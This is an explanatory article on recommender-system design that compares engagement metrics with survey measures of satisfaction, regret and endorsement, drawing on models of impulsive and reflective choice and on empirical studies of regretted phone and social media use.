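# Survey-based satisfaction and regret measures as alternatives to engagement metrics

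## Engagement, satisfaction and regret as measures of a product's value

Survey-based satisfaction and regret measures evaluate an online product by what its users report about it, such as whether a video was worth watching or whether they wish they had stopped an hour earlier. The more common measure, engagement, counts what users do with an item, such as clicking, liking, sharing or watching it. Most large platforms rank content chiefly by the engagement they expect it to get. Since the mid-2010s, some have also surveyed a sample of users, trained models to predict how everyone else would have answered, and used those predictions in ranking.

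A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large stock a particular person sees. According to the Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which grew out of a 2020 workshop, the systems of the mid-1990s relied on users' ratings. GroupLens asked readers of the discussion forum Usenet to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix later used star ratings. But most people would not rate every post they read or film they watched, so designers turned to signals that required no extra effort from users, such as clicks and purchases.

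### The ranking pipeline

Suppose someone opens a video app at eleven in the evening, meaning to watch one or two clips, and stops at two in the morning. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) outlines the stages that selected each clip she saw. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude filter then cuts the remaining items, potentially billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit her. To rank these candidates, models estimate how likely she is to like, comment on or share each one, and how long she will watch it. A last pass compares the top items with one another, so that she does not get ten clips in a row on one topic.

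The formula that turns the separate estimates into a single score is the value function. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified one:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P is a probability, and dwell time is how long the user lingers on the item. In an invented example, a clip with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a comment, 1% of a share and half a unit of expected dwell time scores 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.26. If a classifier also gives it a 20% chance of being clickbait, it loses two points and drops to 0.26. The models may also use the time of day, so if a user tends to keep watching at 1 a.m., expected dwell time and the score both go up at that hour, but no term measures whether she would rather be asleep.

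Companies rarely publish their real weights. Twitter did in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute says it was the first major social media platform to release such a formula. In 2026 the company, now called X, released feed code that again combines predicted actions using positive and negative weights, but PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the documentation omits their values.

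### Why engagement is the default

Every session produces engagement data as a by-product, and Stray and colleagues say this yields many orders of magnitude more data than surveys or paid raters can provide. They define engagement as behaviour, generated in the normal course of use, that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else, which makes it a proxy for value.

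It also works, at least by the standard that companies apply to themselves. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public account of why. It reports on a daylong workshop of 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, including former employees of an eighth platform. The organisers drafted 20 propositions beforehand, and the group spent eight hours discussing and revising them. The authors then added whatever public evidence they could find, including documents leaked from Facebook. The discussion was off the record, so outsiders cannot trace a statement such as "multiple platforms reported" to a company or check it.

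Several platforms at the workshop reported that they had kept some users on chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first, for months or years. Those users spent substantially less time on the product and came back less often. Published figures also show lower use. Facebook found in 2018 that time spent fell by 3% after ten days on a semi-chronological feed and was still falling when the test ended. In a 2020 experiment, time spent was on average 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

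These numbers measure time spent and posts seen, not retention, which is whether people come back at all. For retention, the workshop's case rests more on what platform staff reported. The comparison is also with the full production ranking, which contains quality terms as well as engagement predictions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check from an experiment run without X's cooperation. The researchers randomly assigned users to X's chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made them 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back their use, but had no significant effect on their subjective wellbeing.

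Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the workshop paper, makes a decent argument that holding people's attention is evidence of value. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, he says that someone who returns to a product over months or years is presumably getting something out of it. The argument is weaker for single actions. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user may reply to a post out of anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Brown imagines a user who stops on a video for twelve seconds and lists six possible explanations, all of which look the same in the platform's data. The user may have enjoyed the video and want more, or hate-watched it, or stopped scrolling because a spouse had started talking.

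### Six classes of measure

Much argument about "engagement" runs together things that a platform measures separately. Cunningham and colleagues sort them into six classes.

| Class | What it records | The 2 a.m. viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The active choice to use the product, such as daily active users or sessions | She opens the app again the next evening |
| Engagement | An action on an item | She watches 60 clips and likes three |
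| Quality metric | A score for an item, whoever is viewing it | A classifier marks four of the clips as clickbait |
| Item-level survey | An answer about one specific item | She rates one clip "worth your time" |
| User-level survey | An answer about overall experience or attitude | She reports low satisfaction with the app |
| User control | A setting that affects what she sees later | She mutes a topic |

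Engagement, user controls and survey responses are not always easy to tell apart. A "like" is a kind of feedback, but the workshop authors count it as engagement because other users can see it, and platforms have used the words "see less" both on survey questions and on control buttons. The three differ more clearly in who supplies the data. A small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, and on most platforms only a few percent use any control beyond following accounts. A platform can show a survey question to a random sample of users, which lets it collect the views of less active users if they answer.

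Sources disagree somewhat on how widely platforms use such answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they were already using item-level surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary based partly on conversations with platform designers, calls survey signals "far from pervasive" and says that companies often collect them to gauge general sentiment without using them in ranking. Both may be right, since platforms that sent staff to a one-day workshop on alternatives to engagement are not a random sample.

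### Four senses of "optimizing for" something

A company can survey its users without optimizing for their answers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a measure can act as an objective. It can be a goal for a whole company or team, like daily active users or revenue. It can be a team's goal over six to twelve months, which the company checks against a holdout group of users it keeps on the older version of the product. It can be a launch criterion, used to decide whether a feature ships after a one- or two-week A/B test (a randomized comparison of two versions). Or it can be a term in the value function, where it affects which clip comes next.

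A team's launch criterion can conflict with the company goal it is meant to serve. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms, mainly removing those that penalised clickbait and ad-heavy pages. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A team with a two-week launch criterion would have shipped the worse feed while sincerely trying to serve a company goal of long-run use. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a single platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms run no holdout longer than a business quarter.

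A company can use survey measures at any of the four levels, though some fit better than others. Ranking changes typically shift broad user-level outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, so it takes very large samples to detect the effect, and companies can seldom use these outcomes to decide on a launch. Answers about single items are easier to use, because a company can train a model to predict them, as it does with clicks, and put the predictions directly into the value function.

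### Satisfaction, worth, regret, endorsement and wellbeing

At any level, someone has to choose which questions to ask, and not all questions measure the same thing. The viewer who stopped at 2 a.m. could answer five questions honestly, and the platform could draw a different conclusion from each answer.

Momentary satisfaction is how a person feels about an item while viewing it or just after. At half past midnight, she would sincerely have given most of the clips four or five stars.

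Retrospective worth is a person's later judgement of whether an item was worth the time. It can be lower or higher than their enjoyment while watching. A viewer who spends an evening on clips may remember only one by morning, about fixing a dripping tap. She may also be glad to have seen a documentary that she found heavy going.

Regretted use is use that a person, looking back, wishes had been shorter or had not happened, compared with what they might have done instead. People often regret the session more than any item in it. Someone who watches 60 three-minute clips in one session could judge every clip worth its three minutes and still regret the three hours, because she lost a night's sleep to the whole session. A platform that asked only about items would miss this regret, even if she answered truthfully every time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats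 regret and lost self-control, when meaningful numbers of users report them, as signs that a design is failing those users' long-term preferences.

Endorsement concerns the desire behind the use. Brown uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are the things we find ourselves wanting, and second-order desires, which are the ones we want to have. Ravi Iyer, another of the workshop authors, described the contrast to Hendrix as one between what people want and what they "want to want". Endorsed use is use that a person approves of on reflection. Endorsement and the absence of regret usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. After a miserable week, our viewer might stand by an evening of silly videos even though she regrets being tired at work afterwards. Or she might watch them every night and regret nothing because she never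 thinks about the habit, although she would disown it if she did.

Wellbeing is how a user's life is going, and the app is only one influence on it. Researchers measure it partly by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", and partly through objective conditions like health and income. One late night on the app will barely affect her wellbeing. A year of them might harm it through lost sleep, or might not, if she would otherwise have lain awake worrying. Whether she endorses or regrets a habit doesn't reliably show whether it is bad for her.

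Neither the enjoyment at half past midnight nor the judgement the next morning is automatically the true measure of what a person prefers. The enjoyment was real, and the morning's answer has its own distortions, because people shade their answers toward what others would approve of. Brown comes close to ranking considered judgement above shallow pleasure, since he holds that second-order desires make up who a person really is. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, use the standard terms for the two kinds of evidence: stated preferences for what users say they prefer, and revealed preferences for what their behaviour suggests. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of people whose preferences conflict in this way.

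### A different target or a better route

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people make it a target. This happened early with clicks, as publishers learned to write headlines that attracted clicks but disappointed readers. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time in 2012 was one attempt to find a more reliable measure. Survey answers could also become less reliable if companies made them a target.

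Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in it. If so, survey questions are a better way to pursue a goal platforms already had. A company asks whether a clip was worth the viewer's time because people who keep saying no eventually leave. Multiple platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their models of item-level answers correlated with long-term retention, though not every survey had, and the authors knew of no clear public evidence of the link.

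The Knight-Georgetown Institute instead defines long-term value by users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences, which can include a preference for using the product less. The dating app Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", so the best outcome for a user is to stop using it. A platform pursuing either retention or long-term value in this sense would show the 2 a.m. viewer the same feed as long as stopping at midnight makes her likelier to keep the app for years. If she would be happier opening it twice a week, the two goals would require different feeds, and a company that holds to retention would have reason to drop the survey question or reword it. The question for everything that follows is therefore whether survey measures give platforms a different goal from retention or only a better way to achieve it.

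## Why people choose things they do not endorse

A platform could fail its users even if it aimed only to make them happy, because it has to infer what they want from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model such a platform in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host infers that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach.

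### An impulsive and a reflective decision-maker

The model splits each user into two decision-makers, which the authors call system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is reflective: it looks ahead and takes account of what else the user could be doing. A session of video clips then works like this:

- While the user still wants to be there, each clip has an average value of v to her reflective self. It also costs her W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing.
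- After each clip there is a probability q that she still wants more, and 1 − q that she has had enough. Once she has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to her but still cost W.
- Each clip also has a probability p of appealing to impulse. If it does, she goes on to the next clip without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides, and she leaves if she has had enough.

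On average she wants 1/(1 − q) clips. After that, impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p), which gives two formulas:

Expected clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Greater moreishness raises the first quantity and lowers the second. In three invented feeds, a wanted clip is worth 3, an unwanted clip 0 and the alternative 1, so each wanted clip brings a net gain of 2 and each unwanted clip a net loss of 1.

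| Feed | p | q | Clips wanted | Extra clips | Total watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.80 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.92 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 26 − 1 = 25 |

In an A/B test judged by session length, Feed B would easily beat Feed A because its sessions are more than twice as long, although its users get a ninth of the value. Feed C's sessions are also 14 clips long but give users 25 times as much value as Feed B's, so a platform that measures only session length cannot tell the two feeds apart.

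The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows roughly what will happen if it does. Suppose the platform keeps making Feed B more moreish. Sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.91, where the user watches 15 clips and gets a net value of zero. Beyond that point she stops opening the app, so her use drops from 15 clips to none. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some people go "cold turkey", and note that those who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users. The prediction depends on users forecasting their own behaviour well. Someone who underestimates p would keep opening the app after it had stopped being worth it. The model also leaves out addiction in the full sense, where past use changes the value of later use or of abstaining.

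### Junk food and salad

Moreishness isn't always bad. Some content is like junk food, which is hard to stop consuming and gives little lasting value. Other content is more like salad, where the kinds people want more of also tend to be good for them. Most platforms offer something in between, because a clip that is harder to turn off may also be better.

Suppose the value of a clip in the invented example rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user is then best off at a p of about 0.55, where sessions last about six clips and have a net value of 11.5. The longest sessions, of nearly 20 clips, occur at a p of about 0.94 and have no net value to her. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value until p reaches about 0.55, and a bad one beyond that.

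Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable content for only two reasons. Either it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value.

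So a platform needs to know which kind of content it has, and the paper suggests using surveys to find out. Because survey answers are scarce, it proposes using them to check whether engagement can be trusted, instead of optimising for them directly. If changes that lengthen sessions also raise reported satisfaction, the platform can keep using its behavioural data, but if satisfaction falls, it should rely on engagement less.

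The relation between session length and satisfaction also differs between the two feeds. In Feed A, longer sessions are better on average, at any length. In Feed B, average value rises up to sessions of nine clips and then falls, and sessions of 22 clips or more leave the user worse off than if she had stayed away. A platform could survey people after their sessions to find out whether satisfaction starts to fall beyond a certain length.

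It could also ask how long people had meant to stay. Users of Feed B want five clips and watch 14, and the gap of nine gives an estimate of p. But the paper warns against simply minimizing this regretted use, since a person who never opens the app has none. And in the example where better clips are also harder to stop watching, the user is best off when she still watches about one clip too many per session. Setting p to zero would remove that clip but lower her net value from 11.5 to 10.

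### Inferring value from whether people return

If surveys are scarce, perhaps some other behaviour is more informative than session length. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose looking at when people come back. These researchers at Meta assume that a session which only gratified an impulse makes another visit likelier for a short while, whereas a valuable one has a lasting effect. They represent this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks:

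Rate of visits = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

μ is the user's baseline rate of visits, the sum runs over her past visits, and s is the time since each one. α₁ and α₂ are the numbers of extra visits that a session triggers through impulse and through value, and β₁ and β₂ are how fast the two effects fade. With the settings in the paper's experiments (β₁ = 4, β₂ = 1), after one unit of time the impulse effect falls to 2% of its initial size and the value effect to 37%.

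Visit times are provably enough to separate the two effects if the effects fade at different speeds, the user has seen sufficiently varied content, and what she sees does not depend on when she visited before. The last condition is hard to meet because real feeds constantly adapt to what users do.

The paper tests the method only on synthetic data. It recovered the simulated user's preferences, and ranking by estimated value achieved the highest value possible. Ranking by engagement achieved about half of that, even when the user's impulses conflicted only slightly with what they valued. But one of the tests used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. A person who opened an app 20 times a day would need about 140 years to produce that many, so a platform would have to pool data from similar people, as the paper suggests.

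Lasting habits are a harder problem. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of what the user valued became very poor. By design, the model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which people return regardless of what their last visit was like, so a nightly compulsion would look like something the user values. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a platform could raise its count of daily active users by making every session so tempting that the short-lived effect never wears off. Return visits are better evidence of what users value than watch time, but platforms still need to ask users whether they are glad they came back.

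### Temptation and the alternatives

Showing people more of what they say they value can also fail, because they may not watch it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, report that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

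In this model, every item has two qualities for a given user: enrichment, which is what she really wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. She chooses among the recommended items and whatever is available off the platform, based on a weighted mix of the two. Her ratings also reflect both qualities but put more weight on enrichment, since rating something involves more reflection than picking it. Ratings are therefore better evidence of enrichment than choices are, though temptation still influences them.

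The paper's example is a user whose alternative is online gambling. The version below uses invented scores, and enrichment has a quarter of the weight in choices and three quarters in ratings.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
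| Online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 | (off the platform) |

A system that ranks by ratings recommends the lecture, but the user finds gambling more tempting, so she gambles instead and gets an enrichment of 0. A system that ranks by clicks recommends the cat video, which she watches for an enrichment of 1. The best recommendation is the popular science show, which is neither the highest-rated item nor the one she is most likely to click. If her alternative were studying for an exam, the best choice might be something dull enough that she returns to studying, or no recommendation.

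Simulations with 1,000 users produced the same pattern. When the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings, and the paper's own method did better than both. The paper repeated the exercise with real film ratings from the MovieLens site. Because the data don't record what people were offered and chose, it simulated the choices, and it assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The results are evidence that the method works if the model is right, but not that people behave as the model assumes. The method also requires the platform to know how good a user's alternatives are, which the paper proposes to measure with short surveys about life off the platform.

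Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply a similar idea to outings, where a disappointed user cannot recover the time and money spent. Their system can withhold a recommendation unless it is sufficiently confident that the outing will be worth more than the time and money spent getting there. An alternative rule is to recommend an outing only when the expected loss compared with the user's best option is small. They call this loss "regret", though it is a calculated difference that the user need not feel. They too rely on simulation, because no one can observe how the same evening would have gone without the recommendation.

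Users can also try to retrain the algorithm themselves by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how patient they must be. In this model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self decides for how long. When other users' behaviour pushes the algorithm towards the tempting item, refusing it benefits only a user who looks at least r_b/(r_b − r_a) interactions ahead, where r_b is the reward from the better item and r_a the reward from the tempting one. With rewards of 10 and 8, that is five interactions. The closer the two rewards are, the more patience the user needs. A less patient user gives in and gets the feed that best serves the algorithm's objective.

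A small button for showing disinterest can make it easier to correct an engagement-driven feed, precisely because pressing it takes some effort and brings no direct reward. If the tempting item holds a user's attention twice as long as the better one, and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the number of interactions she must plan ahead falls from 5 to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows their strategies, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact numbers.

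### Does the reflective self deserve priority?

All these models rest on an assumption about which preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could simply describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat System 2's as the "actual" ones. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) makes the same assumption by describing System 2's decisions as "optimal" and System 1's as "biased, random" from the start. It models each decision as coming from System 2 with some probability and otherwise from System 1, and shows how to estimate that probability and the underlying preferences from observed choices. These estimates do not help to decide which set of preferences should count.

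The objection is that people can also be wrong when they reflect on their choices. Someone who watches half an hour of wrestling clips after work, enjoys them and sleeps well may still call it wasted time because the people around her look down on wrestling. If a platform acted on her answer, it would take away a harmless pleasure and record the change as an improvement.

Anwar and colleagues reply that a platform has to serve one self or the other, so ranking by engagement is no more neutral than ranking by enrichment. That seems right, but it does not show which self to serve. They add that users choosing at the outset would always pick the system that favours enrichment, because it better serves the self that is choosing. This is close to circular, since the viewer who stopped at 2 a.m. might have chosen differently if the platform had asked her at half past midnight.

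A better argument for reflection is that it can take more into account. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 1 responds only to the current clip, while system 2 weighs the clips still to come and everything else the user could do with her evening. System 2 need not have highbrow tastes in this model, and it can value a silly video for being fun. The argument fails when guilt leads a person to leave out her own enjoyment when she reflects, as the wrestling fan does.

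Brown offers a way to tell such cases apart. He describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter, but who may realise this only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. Brown agrees with the psychologists he cites that people construct some preferences only when asked about them. He thinks such preferences can still be authentic if the person understands herself well enough to form ones that suit her. On this view, the lawyer's judgement should count for more than the wrestling fan's, because the lawyer has seen where her old ambition came from and the fan has not yet asked herself whose disapproval she is repeating.

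A survey question about regret may therefore create some of the regret it records, and few people consider how their upbringing affects their answer. A platform can still ask what the person would have done instead. In Feed B, nine unwanted clips left the user 9 worse off because her alternative was worth 1 per clip. If she would only have lain awake, and that was worth 0.1 per clip, the same nine clips would leave her 0.9 worse off and the whole session would be worth 13.6 instead of 1, even if she described both evenings as a waste of time.

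## How researchers measure regretted and endorsed use

Whether people say they wasted an evening may depend on when they are asked and how much of the evening the question covers. Researchers outside the platforms have questioned people as they closed an app, offered them money and time limits to see what they would choose, and collected complaints from volunteers. The results are hard to compare because each method uses a different definition of regret.

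### Asking people as they use their phones

In experience sampling, researchers send people short questions during their daily lives instead of asking them to summarise a whole month from memory. Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018) used this method with 45 American adults over two weeks in *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?* An app on participants' phones logged 86,402 uses of other apps and sent a prompt for 9,318 of them, at the start, partway through or just after closing. The researchers allowed at most one prompt per use because they expected an interruption to change what the person did next. Participants who had just closed an app rated how far they had spent their time on "something meaningful" on a seven-point scale.

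Browsing social media scored 0.67 points lower than getting things done, and entertainment scored 0.56 lower. Messaging was not significantly different from getting things done. Opening an app out of habit, instead of for a specific purpose, lowered the score by another 0.68 points for any activity. Scrolling a feed out of habit would therefore score about 1.35 points below a deliberate banking task, with about half of that gap coming from habit. People also seemed to lose their purpose during use, reporting a specific goal in 66% of prompts at the start but only 51% of those partway through.

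But people don't always regret meaningless use. One participant, who worked in customer service, turned to his phone after customers swore at him, and said it kept him calm. A father of three couldn't just leave the room when family life got hectic, so he played games in the kitchen. Lukoff and colleagues call these "micro escapes". Both men found little meaning in the activity but endorsed it as a way of coping. Other participants who used their phones to escape boredom mostly wished they didn't.

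The study's exit survey came closer to measuring endorsement because it asked how often people wished to use their phones for each purpose. Productive use ranked highest and social media lowest, much as in the meaningfulness ratings. Communication scored lower than expected from those ratings and was not significantly different from entertainment, so people can apparently find their messages meaningful without wanting more of them.

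### Regret over particular features

An app like Instagram contains private messages, posts from friends, a search page and a stream of recommended videos, so a rating of the whole app mixes very different activities. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) studied these activities separately in *Reflect, not Regret*. Over a week, they logged which features 29 Android users used in Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk, and asked them about regret. They interviewed the participants afterwards.

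Researchers found three ways people come to regret their social media use. Feeds of followed accounts encourage habitual checking but soon run out of new posts. Recommendations placed next to a useful feature, such as the suggested posts beside Instagram's search box, distract people from what they came to do. Short recommended videos tempt people to watch one more. A platform would need a different remedy for each. For example, choosing better videos does little for someone who opened Instagram to look up a restaurant but was distracted by suggested posts.

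In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied 17 Android users for a week. When a participant opened an app during a sampled stretch of phone use, a prompt asked why they had opened it, and the phone then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session". They rated 3,946 app sessions in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by activity, and its labels matched the researchers' own about 79% of the time on a test sample.

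People most regretted sessions they began with no specific goal, followed by those they began to browse social media. Within the social media apps, they most regretted viewing recommended posts and comment threads, and least regretted messaging and searching. Once the analysis controlled for intention, activity and time spent, the choice of app no longer had a significant effect, although with 17 people a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

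Guo and colleagues explain the pattern with a distinction from the psychology of regret. Outcome regret is disappointment with what one got, such as a dull video. Process regret is dissatisfaction with how one came to do something, and people can feel it even when the result was fine. A user who opens an app for no reason and is shown an excellent video may still dislike how she came to watch it. Ranking better videos higher would reduce her outcome regret but might not reduce her process regret.

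### Overrunning one's own intentions

If process regret matters, people should mind losing control of their time more than the amount of time they spend. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, tested this with 21 mostly undergraduate participants over seven days. In a survey after each social media session, participants reported how much they regretted the session, how meaningful it was, and whether they had spent less or more time than they intended. The analysis included 1,445 responses.

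Regret correlated with session length at 0.20 and with overrunning at 0.48. Squaring these correlations shows that length on its own accounts for 4% of the variation in regret, and overrunning for 23%. When one statistical model included both, the effect of length halved and the effect of overrunning hardly changed. This fits the example of the 2 a.m. viewer, who would probably not regret a three-hour film she had planned to watch.

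Regret was also about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for sessions between midnight and 10 a.m., after allowing for session length. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to lost sleep, though the period also includes morning use. They report that regret also rises after people switch over from a work app, but the evidence is weak because the margin of error around the 0.18-point estimate includes zero. In interviews, however, people said they most regretted using social media to avoid a task.

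The correlation between regret and meaningfulness was only −0.18, so neither question can replace the other. A typology of users in the University of Bristol's *Social media platform tailoring could support more fulfilling use, study finds* supports this. Its "Automatic Browsers" find their use meaningless and regret it, but its "Deeply Invested Users", who connect social media with their identity and goals, also struggle with regret.

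Phone logs could not replace the survey. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model to predict from phone logs, before a session began, whether the phone's owner would regret that session more than usual. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.73 for people whose earlier answers were in its training data, but only 0.54 for people who were not in the data.

### Short videos

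In the same study, YouTube and TikTok had the highest average regret, at 3.8 and 3.6 out of 7, against 1.7 for LinkedIn. But these scores are for whole sessions, and a TikTok session may contain dozens of videos. Users can give researchers a far more detailed record by downloading and donating their TikTok viewing history. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) matches histories covering 4.2 million views with an addiction questionnaire, and classes 27% of the participants as highly likely to be addicted. Because the questionnaire is about the person, it can show how the habits of heavy users differ but not which videos they regret watching. The viewing times are also estimates, because TikTok's files record only when each video started.

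Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, study reactions closer to the level of individual items. They define tolerance as continuing with something after realising that one isn't interested, as when a viewer speeds through a disappointing video to the end. Their two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, described everyday examples instead of using the word "tolerance". Respondents reported wasted time and frustration, and said such experiences made them less enthusiastic about the service.

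The researchers then looked for the same behaviour in the logs of shopping and short-video platforms, where users who showed more of it were less active. Bad recommendations may drive people away, or people who are already losing interest may skim more. An A/B test on a video platform with millions of users provides better evidence for the first explanation. When the system stopped treating tolerance as interest, the share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. Even a platform that cares only about retention therefore has a reason to reduce this kind of regret. It may not have the same reason to reduce the regret of a viewer who loved every clip but stayed up until two watching.

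### Inferring a self-control problem from choices

Economists tend to distrust ratings because people can say they regret something without giving anything up. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) instead studied how roughly 2,000 American adults chose to manage their future phone use. Some received an app that let them set daily time limits on their phones.

Suppose that on Sunday a woman can set a limit of one hour on Monday's social media use. If she expects to make good decisions on Monday, the limit is useless to her, because she could stop after an hour without it, and it might get in her way. She has a reason to set it only if she expects to want more on Monday than she now thinks she should have. People given such limits used them without being paid to, and cut their use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

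Demand for limits reveals only the problems that people foresee. Someone who wrongly believes he will stop after an hour sees no need for a limit, so on this test he looks like someone with perfect self-control. The economists therefore also asked people to predict their own use. A rainy weekend could explain one wrong forecast, but people on average used their phones somewhat more than they had predicted. This consistent error suggests that they underestimate their own temptation.

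A separate group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut 56 minutes a day and were still using their phones less after the payments ended, which is evidence of habit. The economists fitted a model to all these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

The 31% figure is the difference between actual use and the use the model predicts for the same people without self-control problems, not the share of minutes people regret. It treats people's earlier plans as the standard for judging their later use. The experiment also ran in the spring of 2020, when lockdowns had closed off many alternative activities. The measure's great advantage is that it includes all excess use, even sessions too short for anyone to bother regretting.

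### Users who would rather nobody had the app

A person can also have perfect self-control and still wish an app did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first measured how much they would have to pay a student to give up an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic reasoning, the apps are worth at least that much to their users.

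The amount students would need to be paid to quit a platform on their own includes compensation for being left out. So the economists also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, if the other students at their university quit too. On average, users were willing to pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

The two answers are consistent. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $28 worse off when everybody has it. If only she left, she would lose another $59, making her $87 worse off. She therefore stays, although she would prefer a world without TikTok. The economists call this a product market trap.

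A student in this position may not regret a single session, and could truthfully tell a researcher so, because opening TikTok may be the right decision every time while her friends are on it. The method also has limits. Students may not have believed that the researchers could get a whole campus off TikTok, and a student who doesn't expect to pay can express disapproval of an app without risking any money. The answers also only cover whether students want the product to exist, so they don't help the company decide which video to show next.

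### Reports from volunteers

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, studied regret about individual videos. In 2019 it collected stories of recommendations that people regretted following, and it later gave volunteers a browser extension, RegretsReporter, for reporting such videos as they came across them. According to its 2021 report, *YouTube Regrets*, 37,380 volunteers signed up and flagged 3,362 videos, 71% of which YouTube had recommended to them.

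There were nine reports per hundred volunteers, but regret may have been more common than that, because some volunteers may have had regrets and forgotten about the button. Recommended videos made up 71% of the reports, but this does not show that recommendations cause regret. YouTube's algorithm drives most of the site's views, and if it supplied 71% of what the volunteers watched, they were no more likely to report a recommended video than any other.

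The larger problem is that volunteers may not represent all users. Suppose that, in a hypothetical population of a million users, 10% often regret what they watch. If 2% of that group install the extension but only 0.1% of the other users do, the sample will have 2,000 regretful volunteers and 900 contented ones. People who often have regrets would then make up 69% of the sample, compared with 10% of the population. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would not change that percentage. Mozilla's later study of YouTube's feedback buttons used data from 22,722 volunteers and nearly 568 million recommended videos, but researchers cannot tell from even a sample that large how common regret is among YouTube's users.

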